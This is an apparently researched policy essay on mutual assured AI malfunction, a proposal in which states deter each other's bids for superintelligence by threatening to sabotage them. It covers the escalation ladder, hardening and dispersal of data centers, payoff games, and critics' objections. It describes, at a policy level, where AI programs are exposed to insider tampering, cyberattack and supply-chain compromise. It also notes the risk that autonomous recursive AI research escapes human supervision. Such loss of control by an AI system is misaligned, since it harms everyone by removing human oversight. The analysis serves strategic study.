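# Revealing AI Programs That Can Survive Attack: How Rivals Might Respond under Sabotage-Based Deterrence

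## What is sabotage-based deterrence of AI programs?

Sabotage-based deterrence is the idea that powerful states could keep one another from seizing dominance through artificial intelligence by threatening to disable any program aimed at it. The best-known version is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization; Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower would have been destroyed in turn if it had launched a nuclear attack.

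Sabotage-based deterrence concerns AI programs that aim to build superintelligence. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks described superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than the world's experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, including weapons research and AI research.

### Why a state would sabotage a rival's project

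The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* briefly states the dilemma behind sabotage-based deterrence. A state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger, including the builder, if it loses control. Both outcomes are bad for a rival, so it has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

One concern is that a state could use AI to gain control over all others. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, bases this concern more on speed than on any particular weapon. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else could answer them. Some of those weapons might undo nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks's examples are AI that finds submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a missile defense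 good enough to blunt an enemy's retaliation. The result would be a strategic monopoly, in which one state's AI advantage leaves all others subject to its will. Promises to use the advantage kindly would not help much, since Russia, in Hendrycks and Khoja's example, would hardly find American assurances comforting.

Whether AI could deliver such a monopoly is disputed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to an acceptable level, which depends on a set of demanding technical conditions. But the paper allows that foreign governments might still be extremely worried and tempted by preventive conflict. This fear is enough to motivate sabotage, even if AI would never have delivered the monopoly.

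The danger of losing control comes mainly from what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks illustrated this to Frazier and colleagues with a company that has about 200 human researchers and gains 100,000 AI researchers, all world-class and working at 100 times human speed. Taken literally, these illustrative figures amount to ten million researcher-years of work in a single year, and nobody could supervise much of it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even allies of the state running the recursion would have reason for alarm, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

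### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the means of interference as a ladder, from the quietest to the most violent.

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies learn what the other side is building, how far along it is and where its weak points lie. This does no damage by itself, but the higher rungs depend on it. Hendrycks thinks China would hardly need to try harder than it does, since in his words the United States is "basically an open book" on AI.
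2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly interfere with a project so that it runs slowly or produces a disappointing model. Ideally, from the saboteur's point of view, the developers put the failure down to bad luck or bad engineering.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** The attacker stops hiding the fact of an attack and uses computer intrusion to disrupt data centers or the power and cooling on which they depend.
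4. **Physical attack.** The attacker strikes the facilities with conventional weapons. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the proposal as extending to strikes on energy infrastructure as well as on computing sites. Hendrycks himself considers physical strikes "pretty needless" if cyberattacks on a site and its power supply can do the job.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens or hits things that have nothing to do with AI, or moves up the ordinary ladder of military escalation.

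A maiming attack is any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, from covert tampering to missile strikes. A narrow strike hits only the AI project, while a broad attack also hits what supports the project or assets unrelated to AI. This distinction does not exactly match the divide between the fourth and fifth rungs of the ladder. A missile that destroys one isolated computing hall is a narrow strike, while a cyberattack on a power station that also serves a city is a broad attack, although it sits lower on the ladder.

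The study of war distinguishes a preemptive attack, which aims to forestall an imminent danger, from a preventive attack, which aims to stop one expected later. Writers on MAIM use the words loosely. The original paper refers to "preventive sabotage", whereas Hendrycks and Khoja call the arrangement preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Most of what they describe is preventive under the strict definitions, because a state that sabotages a project a year before it might yield superintelligence is acting on a forecast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have resorted to preventive war before when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash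 ask whether AI could tempt states to do so again, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to others.

The other distinction is between deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm an attacker in return, and deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that the attack would fail. MAD works by punishment. MAIM applies denial to AI projects, so that a state racing for dominance would lose its project and gain nothing by racing. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM requires no retaliation and can work even when nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. The top rung is an exception, because a threat to unrelated assets is a threat of punishment. Protecting an AI program is also a form of denial, since it aims to convince rivals that their sabotage would fail.

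### Does the arrangement already exist?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM partly as a recommendation and partly as a description of the position AI superpowers are already in. They argue that no treaty has to create it, because the dilemma above gives states the motive for sabotage and they already have the means. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI programs are vulnerable because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake.

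This conflicts somewhat with what Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues in the month the paper appeared. He said he was describing where the world might be later, and he did not claim that China was talking about such things at the time. Perhaps the best reconciliation is that the vulnerability exists by default, and the deliberate threat would come once leaders took superintelligence seriously. Some analysts doubt even that. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, rejects the threat as not credible.

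As of early December 2026, no government is known to have adopted MAIM as doctrine. The Center for AI Safety has publicized calls for policymakers to put the strategy into action, but more recent policy literature still treats the matter as open. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, states that a national AI deterrence strategy would fill "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". The strategy it recommends differs from MAIM because it would deter theft and sabotage of American AI by threatening sanctions and diplomatic consequences, not by threatening other countries' AI programs. In August, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advised the United States to hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AI at about human level across a wide range of tasks).

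Official policy has taken other directions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race, primarily with China. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. But a state could prepare to sabotage a rival's data centers without announcing a doctrine, and *AI Security Priorities* predicts that the internal half of any American deterrence policy would be largely classified.

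Like MAIM, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) keeps force as an option. This draft treaty with commentary provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that pursues superintelligence. These could include narrowly targeted airstrikes, as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, and they would have to stop once the threat was gone. The treaty would set common rules for when force is acceptable, whereas the simplest form of MAIM leaves each state to judge for itself.

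### Keeping the threat stable

The proposal acknowledges that a world in which states sabotage one another whenever they are alarmed would be dangerous, and its recommendations aim to make that default more predictable. It says states should make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that a cyberattack is not mistaken for the start of a general war. They should also discuss redlines, meaning the activities that would provoke sabotage, with intelligence recursion as the leading candidate. Data centers should be built away from cities. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear planning, the practice of aiming at military bases instead of populations. He worries that an attack on a power plant that also supplies a city would hurt far more people than necessary. The proposal also calls for better espionage and better cyber weapons, on the grounds that a state with precise tools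 has less need of missiles. Over time, inspections and other verification would replace some of the spying.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI programs in ways that others could take for a drastic escalation. This restraint resembles the Cold War limits on missile defense, and it is the measure that matters most for a disclosure of protection. Hendrycks is skeptical of superpower-proof security even for information. He told Frazier and colleagues that it would take many years, damage competitiveness, and probably make matters less stable. By contrast, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND study, recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, as part of a strategy that is expressly not about winning the race.

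### What a state could protect

Hardening means making a site or system harder to damage, for example by burying it, defending it, or securing its software and staff. Dispersal means spreading AI capacity over many sites so that no single attack stops it. If a state does enough of either, its program may reach unstrikability, meaning that no attack a rival is willing to make would stop the program for long.

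The terms "willing" and "for long" are weak points in that last definition. A program may be safe from a rival that would never risk open war but exposed to the same rival a year later, when it has become more frightened, even if the program itself hasn't changed. How long an attack stops a program depends on how quickly the program can recover, as well as how hard it is to hit. Suppose one state has twelve linked sites, loses three of them and is back at full speed in two weeks, while another has a single bunker that is very hard to hit but would take two years to replace. The dispersed program may be the harder one to stop.

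An AI program also has several parts, and a state can protect some while leaving others exposed. Developers build new models on training clusters, which are large groups of specialized chips. The finished model runs on other computers, often in other places. The model itself is a file of numbers called weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. All of this requires electricity, a supply of new chips and skilled staff. The pairings in the table are inferences from these facts and don't come from any of the works above.

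| Part of the program | A way to protect it | What that leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | Burial, air defense, several linked sites | Tampering from inside with data or code |
| Computers that run finished models | Spare capacity in many places | Faults in software that all the sites share |
| Model weights | Strict access controls, offline backups | The hardware needed to run them |
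| Power | On-site generation, reserves | Fuel deliveries, cooling water |
| Chip supply | Stockpiles, domestic factories | Flaws planted before delivery |
| Staff | Vetting, secure workplaces | Recruitment or coercion of those who pass |

Several of these weak points lie outside the data center. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists attacks through space, cyberspace and supply chains as well as physical strikes, and suggests that an adversary could also stir up local resentment against the electrical and water projects that data centers need. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out that chips are largely fabricated and packaged in Taiwan. Components from existing supply chains could carry Chinese sabotage tools into the most sensitive American facilities, and moving production home would take years. Hendrycks is concerned that a foreign government can put pressure on researchers through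 relatives who still live in its territory.

Protection against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. A compromised engineer could still sabotage a facility under fifty meters of rock, and a missile could destroy one with excellent software security. Some protective measures also make other attacks easier. Each backup copy of the weights makes the model harder to destroy but gives a thief another copy to steal. A state that announces a "survivable" program therefore tells its rival little unless it also says which parts would survive, against what kind of attack, and how soon the rest would recover.

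If it does add all that protection and the rival believes it, the rival may conclude that an attack is pointless and leave the program alone. It may instead conclude that it must attack soon, before all the protection is finished. Or it may decide that a narrow strike will no longer work and that it needs a broad attack on the power grid, the chip supply or something unrelated to AI.

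## Why would protecting an AI program count as defection?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed MAIM, calls for states to agree not to fortify their AI data centers, an idea modeled on Cold War limits on missile defense. Game theorists would call a state that fortifies anyway a defector, because it improves its own position but prevents an outcome that would have been better for everyone. The label fits only if leaving AI programs open to attack is better for everyone.

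### The argument from missile defense

The case against fortification has six steps:

1. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction kept either superpower from launching a nuclear attack.
2. Missile defenses threatened this balance, since a state that could shoot down incoming missiles might stop fearing retaliation.
3. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.
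4. The threat of sabotage restrains AI programs in a similar way, but only while the programs remain vulnerable.
5. Fortified data centers would end this vulnerability, and even rumors of fortification would frighten a rival.
6. States should therefore reach formal understandings not to fortify.

A missile shield is dangerous mostly because its owner can combine it with a surprise attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. Against a full attack the shield is nearly useless. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the other side's missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 100. Both sides know this, so in a crisis the owner has a reason to attack and the other side has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles.

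Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for most of the 1960s, also saw a slower danger. In a September 1967 speech, recorded in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he argued that a heavy American shield would push the Soviets to build enough extra missiles to cancel it out. According to the State Department's official history, he expected the United States to spend many billions of dollars more for no real gain in protection. He had tried to explain the problem to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit that June, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". It apparently wasn't obvious to Kosygin that a shield could be a threat, and a rival today may not see protection the way a MAIM theorist does either.

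The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) cites both concerns, the race in offensive arms and the risk of nuclear war. It does not mention keeping populations vulnerable, although the treaty's ban on nationwide defenses had that effect. The treaty's supporters did not all have the same reason for backing it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how they pursued disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree to limit protection, but weaker evidence that they will do so because they accept being vulnerable.

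Even if history bears out the first three steps, the argument depends on the two about AI. The point about rumors also matters for disclosure. If a rumor is enough to alarm a rival, a state cannot avoid the problem by fortifying in secret, and even a state that has fortified nothing may face the same problem. Disclosure replaces the rumor with more definite information, which could be more or less alarming than what the rival had imagined.

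### Security against terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states secure their data centers well enough to stop terrorists, but advise against trying to keep out superpowers. On a common five-level scale of AI security, this means aiming for level 3 or 4, which covers non-state attackers and insiders, rather than level 5, which is meant to keep out the most capable states.

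In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks described what security against a superpower would require of American companies. He estimated that Chinese nationals made up a double-digit percentage of their top researchers, and he thought dismissing them would ruin the companies' competitiveness. The remaining staff might need security clearances and perhaps a new workplace in the desert. Even then, a foreign agency could learn a lot from the phones of a few decision makers. He preferred the example of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states gave up some secrecy by letting others observe their territory from the air.

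The advice implies that protection is acceptable as long as a superpower could still get through. That test would be hard to apply. Vetting that catches people recruited by terrorists may also catch people recruited by foreign intelligence services. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that capable AI hackers could spread to rogue actors. If a small group could rent skills that only intelligence agencies used to have, security against terrorists would have to approach the level needed against superpowers. A state could therefore follow the advice and still gradually shut its rivals out.

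The ABM Treaty's negotiators could set limits more easily because they were restricting launchers, interceptors and radars, which satellites could count. They also barred either side from deliberately hiding these from the other's surveillance. From space, a rival might see an air-defense battery or a large excavation at a data center, but not how good the laboratory's software security was. To judge that, it would have to rely on spies, the state's own disclosures or rumors.

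### Four meanings of defection

In the plainest sense, defecting means breaking an agreement. No agreement against fortifying data centers exists, so fortifying them isn't defection in that sense. The proposal only recommends formal understandings.

If MAIM is already the default condition, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, a state could also defect by leaving a tacit arrangement. But a tacit arrangement still involves some restraint, and no government is known to have left its data centers exposed for the sake of stability. They are exposed today mainly because protecting them is difficult, so it is hard to accuse a state that protects them of abandoning an understanding it did not know about.

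Protection can also remove a rival's option to sabotage a program, whatever the two states have agreed or intended. If Chinese agencies could disable an American training cluster last year and cannot do so now, China has lost some control over its own security, even if the Americans were only worried about terrorists.

Finally, protection might reveal hostile intent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states would have "ample confirmation" of a rival's belligerence if it hardened its program and kept rejecting transparency and negotiation even after those states had stepped up their interference. Much of the evidence in this scenario comes from the refusals. Hardening alone is weaker evidence, because a peaceful state might also harden. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the disclosing state seeks dominance. If 90% of dominance-seeking states would harden and 60%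 of defensive ones would too, then news of hardening raises the estimate only to about 27%. If just 10% of defensive states would harden, it rises to about 69%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that protection is weaker evidence of hostility when states have more innocent reasons for it.

The argument against fortification depends mainly on the rival losing the option to disable the state's program. It would apply even if the two states had no agreement and the fortifying state had good intentions. But locking a door also takes an option away from a burglar, and that isn't defection. The argument therefore also requires the assumption that both states would be better off if each could still disable the other's program.

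### Did Cold War peace depend on protection?

Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, disputes this assumption in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. In his account, peace held because each side had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back (a secure second strike), and political leaders understood that striking first was futile. MAIM's threats, by contrast, work only if attacks succeed. Mazarr's alternative strategy therefore includes hardening and dispersal.

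Officials at the time described deterrence in much the same way. A statement in the files of the LBJ Presidential Library (2025) says the American deterrent rested on the ability to absorb any surprise attack, even without warning, and still destroy the attacker. The Defense Department's official history *SALT II* uses "strategic stability" to mean that neither side's forces are arranged in a way that tempts the other to strike first. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, likewise attributes MAD's success to the near-certainty of devastating retaliation. Cold War game theorists often modeled a first strike as the act of defection. By that standard, the saboteur would be the defector in an AI standoff, and a state that protected its program would make defection less attractive.

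But for a secure second strike, each side needed both missiles that would survive an attack and undefended targets to aim them at. The ABM Treaty reflected both needs. It banned a defense of the whole country but originally allowed each side up to 100 interceptors around its capital and another 100 around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The American site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, protected silos (State Department, 1972). Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger had wanted to defend missile sites from the start, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. Mazarr's objection draws on the protection of missiles, while the case against fortification draws on the need for undefended targets. Which is the better guide depends on whether an AI project is more like the missiles or the targets.

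An AI project would be like a missile silo if its main purpose were to help a state retaliate. Computers that run finished models for military communications or cyber defense might qualify, and protecting them could make a surprise attack less tempting. A training cluster fits the comparison poorly because destroying it would not disarm a nuclear power, whose submarines would still be at sea. A training cluster can also produce something far more powerful than its owner had before, whereas a silo holds much the same missile from year to year.

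MAIM holds an AI project hostage, much as Cold War deterrence held cities hostage. The project's owner behaves well for fear of losing it, and protecting it would weaken that fear. However, the project is also the danger. Rivals may want to destroy it to stop it from growing into a weapon, whereas nobody in the Cold War had that reason to destroy Leningrad.

A frontier training project resembles a **missile defense** because it might produce one. If superintelligence could design the kind of shield that Hendrycks fears, the project would be something like a factory for missile defenses, among other weapons. The ABM Treaty is a partial precedent, since it prohibited even a "base" for a nationwide defense, such as certain large radars, before anyone had built the defense. But the negotiators knew what such radars could do, whereas nobody knows what a particular training run will produce.

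Judging by these comparisons, which are inferences from the history, a bid for superintelligence most resembles a weapons program under construction. Mazarr's objection therefore applies more strongly to the computers that a state's defenses already depend on than to the clusters it uses to train new models.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reply to critics who judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. They argue that a secure second strike is irrelevant to MAIM because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They use the comparison with MAD for teaching and base their argument on the features of AI. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the analogy was meant to point to shared vulnerabilities, which states also have in their power grids and financial systems. If MAIM was never meant to copy MAD, reversing part of MAD is not a serious problem for it.

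But if MAD is only a teaching aid, the ABM Treaty can't be much more than that either, and the first half of the argument against fortification no longer supports its conclusion. The argument then rests on the claim that an AI project nobody can stop is more dangerous than one rivals can stop. This may well be true if an intelligence recursion could carry one state far ahead within months. Mazarr, however, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would offer absolute dominance. He and the defenders of MAIM disagree about hardening largely because they disagree about how AI will develop.

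### Two games with the same choices

Two simple games make the disagreement more precise. Each of two states decides whether to protect its AI program or leave it vulnerable, without knowing what the other will do. The tables list one state's payoffs, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and its rival's follow the same pattern. The numbers are illustrative.

In the first game, mutual vulnerability is better than mutual protection:

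| | Rival stays vulnerable | Rival protects |
|---|---|---|
| **State stays vulnerable** | 3 | 1 |
| **State protects** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival stays vulnerable, the state gets 4 by protecting its program and 3 by not protecting it. If the rival protects, the state gets 2 by protecting and 1 by not protecting. Protection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both protect and get 2, although both would get 3 if neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines as a game in which defection is the dominant strategy even though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Protection is the dominant strategy here, so it counts as defection, and an enforceable agreement not to protect would help both states.

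In the second game, mutual protection is the best outcome of all:

| | Rival stays vulnerable | Rival protects |
|---|---|---|
| **State stays vulnerable** | 2 | 1 |
| **State protects** | 3 | 4 |

Protection is again the dominant strategy. A state that protects its program gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival stays vulnerable, and 4 instead of 1 if its rival also protects. Both states therefore protect, and each gets its highest payoff, 4. A treaty banning protection would reduce each state's payoff to 2.

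The second game also lowers the payoff for being the only protected state, but the dilemma disappears even without that change. If only the first game's payoffs for mutual vulnerability and mutual protection are swapped, so that they become 2 and 3 respectively, protection remains dominant and both states now prefer the result to mutual vulnerability. Whether protection counts as defection therefore depends on how states rank those two outcomes. An observer couldn't infer that ranking from states' behavior, because they protect in every version.

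Someone who fears monopoly or loss of control more than sabotage will prefer mutual vulnerability to mutual protection, because nobody can stop a dangerous project if both sides are protected. Mutual protection will tend to appeal more to someone who fears war over ambiguous intelligence. A state that leads in AI has more to lose from sabotage, so it might prefer mutual protection while its trailing rival prefers mutual vulnerability. The leader could then disclose its protection as a contribution to stability, and the rival could sincerely treat that protection as a defection.

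Both games also leave out the possibility that a rival attacks while a state is building its protection. Suppose that in the first game a state that protects alone faces a one-in-three chance of such an attack, and that being attacked is worth 0. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to about 2.7, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual vulnerability. A state now does best to stay vulnerable if its rival does, though it should still protect itself if its rival does. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, and restraint can last in it if each side trusts the other to show restraint too. MAIM's defenders need something like this to be true, because an informal understanding would quickly collapse in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

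### Root's models of sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND in June, is the most direct attempt to model these incentives. Root began with a single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produced the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium was mutual sabotage. He then added repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that result from AI breakthroughs. Each addition strengthened the incentive to compete and made the situation less stable.

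The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often makes cooperation easier by giving players who expect to meet again a reason to behave. One plausible explanation is that the loser of a race for decisive advantage may not get another round, so the prospect of future punishment restrains nobody. Preemption could add to the problem, since a state that fears being struck first gains a reason to strike. However, Root found a possible route to cooperation once he included cumulative dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and proliferation.

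Root treats sabotage as the uncooperative choice, so his results do not make protection a defection. They may even support protection. Suppose that mutual restraint gives each state 3 points, sabotaging alone gives 4, being the only victim gives 1, and mutual sabotage gives 2. Both states choose sabotage. Now suppose that attacks on either program always fail and that the attacker loses half a point. A state gets 3 if it holds back and 2.5 if it attacks, whatever the other does, so protection solves the dilemma by leading both to hold back.

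But this assumes that restraint is still worth 3 once neither state can stop the other. If the threat of sabotage had been keeping both away from an intelligence recursion, restraint might be worth only 1.5 without that threat. Attacking would then give 1, so the states would still leave each other alone, but both would be worse off than when they were sabotaging each other.

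## Is there a sabotage threat for protection to remove?

All of these games assume that each state could disable the other's program and might do so. If a rival could never have stopped the program, or would never have tried, learning that the program is well protected gives the rival no reason to change its plans.

The sabotage threat is real only if a rival would gain from a maiming attack, which requires *q × p × V* to be greater than *C*. Here *q* is the probability that the program really threatens the rival, *p* is the probability that an attack would stop it for long enough to matter, *V* is the value of stopping a real threat, and *C* is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 100, *C* is 20 and *q* is 50%. Attacking is then worthwhile if *p* is above 40%. Protection that cuts *p* from 60% to 20% would prevent an attack, but cutting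 it from 30% to 10% would change nothing, because the rival would not have attacked anyway. If *q* is only 10%, even an attack that is certain to work isn't worthwhile. Critics of MAIM have raised doubts about all four terms.

### Could an attack stop the program?

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons. If they are right, the physical attacks on the escalation ladder would either be too weak or risk starting a nuclear war.

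Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss the number of targets. They come closest when explaining why AI is vulnerable, where they stress how much frontier development depends on enormous data centers and a fragile supply of chips. To interrupt one training run, an attacker may need to hit only the site where it is happening. Keeping a country from ever building superintelligence would require hitting many more sites, since developers could move their work to whichever ones were left. The RAND objection is therefore strong against trying to prevent superintelligence permanently, but fairly weak against interrupting a single run.

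Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage can reliably achieve even the smaller aim. A cyberattack may not halt development completely, a state can rebuild a destroyed data center, and developers can restart training somewhere else. They add that new training methods are making AI less dependent on any particular building.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on hardening, which leaves less for research. Interference also shows how alarmed other states are and how much further they might go. This is a reasonable defense, but it lowers the standard from stopping a program to slowing it. A threat of delay is valuable mainly to a rival that can use the time to catch up or negotiate.

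A saboteur must also be able to keep causing delays. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence, ask in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) whether a state could keep sabotaging a rival for as long as necessary. Suppose a project needs 12 more months of work, and a rival can attack it every six months. If each attack sets the project back four months, the project makes only two months of progress in every six and takes three years to finish. If better backups cut the damage to two months per attack, it finishes in 18 months. These figures are illustrative, but they show that protection can greatly reduce delay even if a rival can still attack the program.

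In practice the damage would probably shrink over time, because defenders learn from each intrusion. Hendrycks and Khoja expect interventions to escalate, so a rival whose cyberattacks had stopped working would try something stronger instead of repeating them. Escalation solves the problem of repeated attacks losing their effect only if the rival is willing to keep escalating.

Rehman and his colleagues also question whether the threat of sabotage could deter a state even if the sabotage would succeed. A state that gives up its program loses about what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that no state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected steadily rising interference. Much depends on what the state risks by trying. A government may be willing to risk a few billion dollars on a program that will probably be sabotaged,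 but much less willing to risk its chip supply for the next several years. Protection makes trying more attractive because it raises the chance that the program survives.

### Would a rival know when to attack?

The RAND critics' other main objection is that states have no clear threshold for when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, an AI program advances in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack.

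Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion would be such a step and would clearly warrant disruption. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. Courts enforce laws that use words like "reasonable", and American generals have never specified exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response. They concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not influence anyone's behavior.

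David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja write that it would take months to years according to most projections. They suggest drawing the line at an earlier activity if those projections turn out to be wrong.

Barnett and Scher question whether a rival could monitor such a line. Whether humans still direct a company's research depends on how its staff work, which a satellite can't photograph. A spy inside the company might know, though even employees could disagree about what counts as full autonomy.

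The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) gives the most detailed version of this criticism. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, he argues that chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch but unreliable signs of progress. His example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 with far less infrastructure than comparable American models needed, partly through better algorithms, and the model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

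Arnold describes three further difficulties. Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. It may also happen in a dozen or more laboratories, some with several sites, which would stretch those agencies thin. And spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its technology, so monitoring could itself raise tensions. He thinks monitoring is currently easier for China, because American laboratories are less secure and Chinese companies work closely with their government, although the models that Chinese companies publish openly give Americans some insight.

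These difficulties could lead to false positives or false negatives. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a bid for superintelligence, when China is only planning a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, American spies miss an important new model design and do nothing until it is too late.

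Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections and regular talks to improve visibility. Their argument is a fair defense of MAIM, but a state deciding whether to disclose its protection has to deal with the threat as it is, even though MAIM did not cause the poor visibility.

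The threat of sabotage remains when rivals can't see each other's AI programs clearly, but a rival may then attack a harmless program and leave a dangerous one alone. Protection would block attacks on either kind of program, so even a state with a harmless program has a good reason to want it.

### Would a rival accept the risk?

Even a rival that found the right target at the right time would have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney also note that most people consider training an AI model normal business and firing missiles at a data center outrageous.

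Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do, much as they changed toward MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But one of their examples partly supports the critics. They argue that vague threats can deter, because no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never said exactly where its limits are. Cutting power to data centers is one of the main ways to sabotage an AI program, so the same vague threat may already be deterring the kind of attack that MAIM relies on.

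Attitudes toward data centers may already be changing. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian forces sent drones against Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply. But Iran was already at war, and the sites it hit provided ordinary cloud services. The strikes are good evidence that data centers are easy to damage physically, but much weaker evidence that China or the United States would attack the other's training clusters in peacetime.

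Governments may also decide that superintelligence is not worth fighting over. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that people easily overstate the military advantage of being first, because enemies adapt and because even a perfect intelligence would face the usual obstacles to decisive victory in a major war. Policymakers who believed this would have little reason to attack preventively. In the rule above, *V* would be too small for protection to make a difference.

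### How well can a state protect a program?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that building a frontier data center underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. If an ordinary data center takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten. A state that expects superintelligence within five years would finish too late for the protection to matter, unless it had started well before anyone else was worried.

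The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway already operates underground, in a former mine, and uses cold water from a fjord for cooling. Doing the same for AI training is difficult because of its scale. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, a training cluster can contain more than 100,000 specialized chips, and a single training run may soon need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to be carried out of the mountain. The cooling equipment and power lines would still have to reach the surface, where a rival could attack them.

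Burial also does not fix lax security at the laboratories or the fragile chip supply. The laboratories may have a bigger problem than lax security, as *America's Superintelligence Project* suggests that countries besides China have probably penetrated them. Hendrycks and Khoja think that fixing every weakness at once would take so much time and effort that the state would fall behind its competitors.

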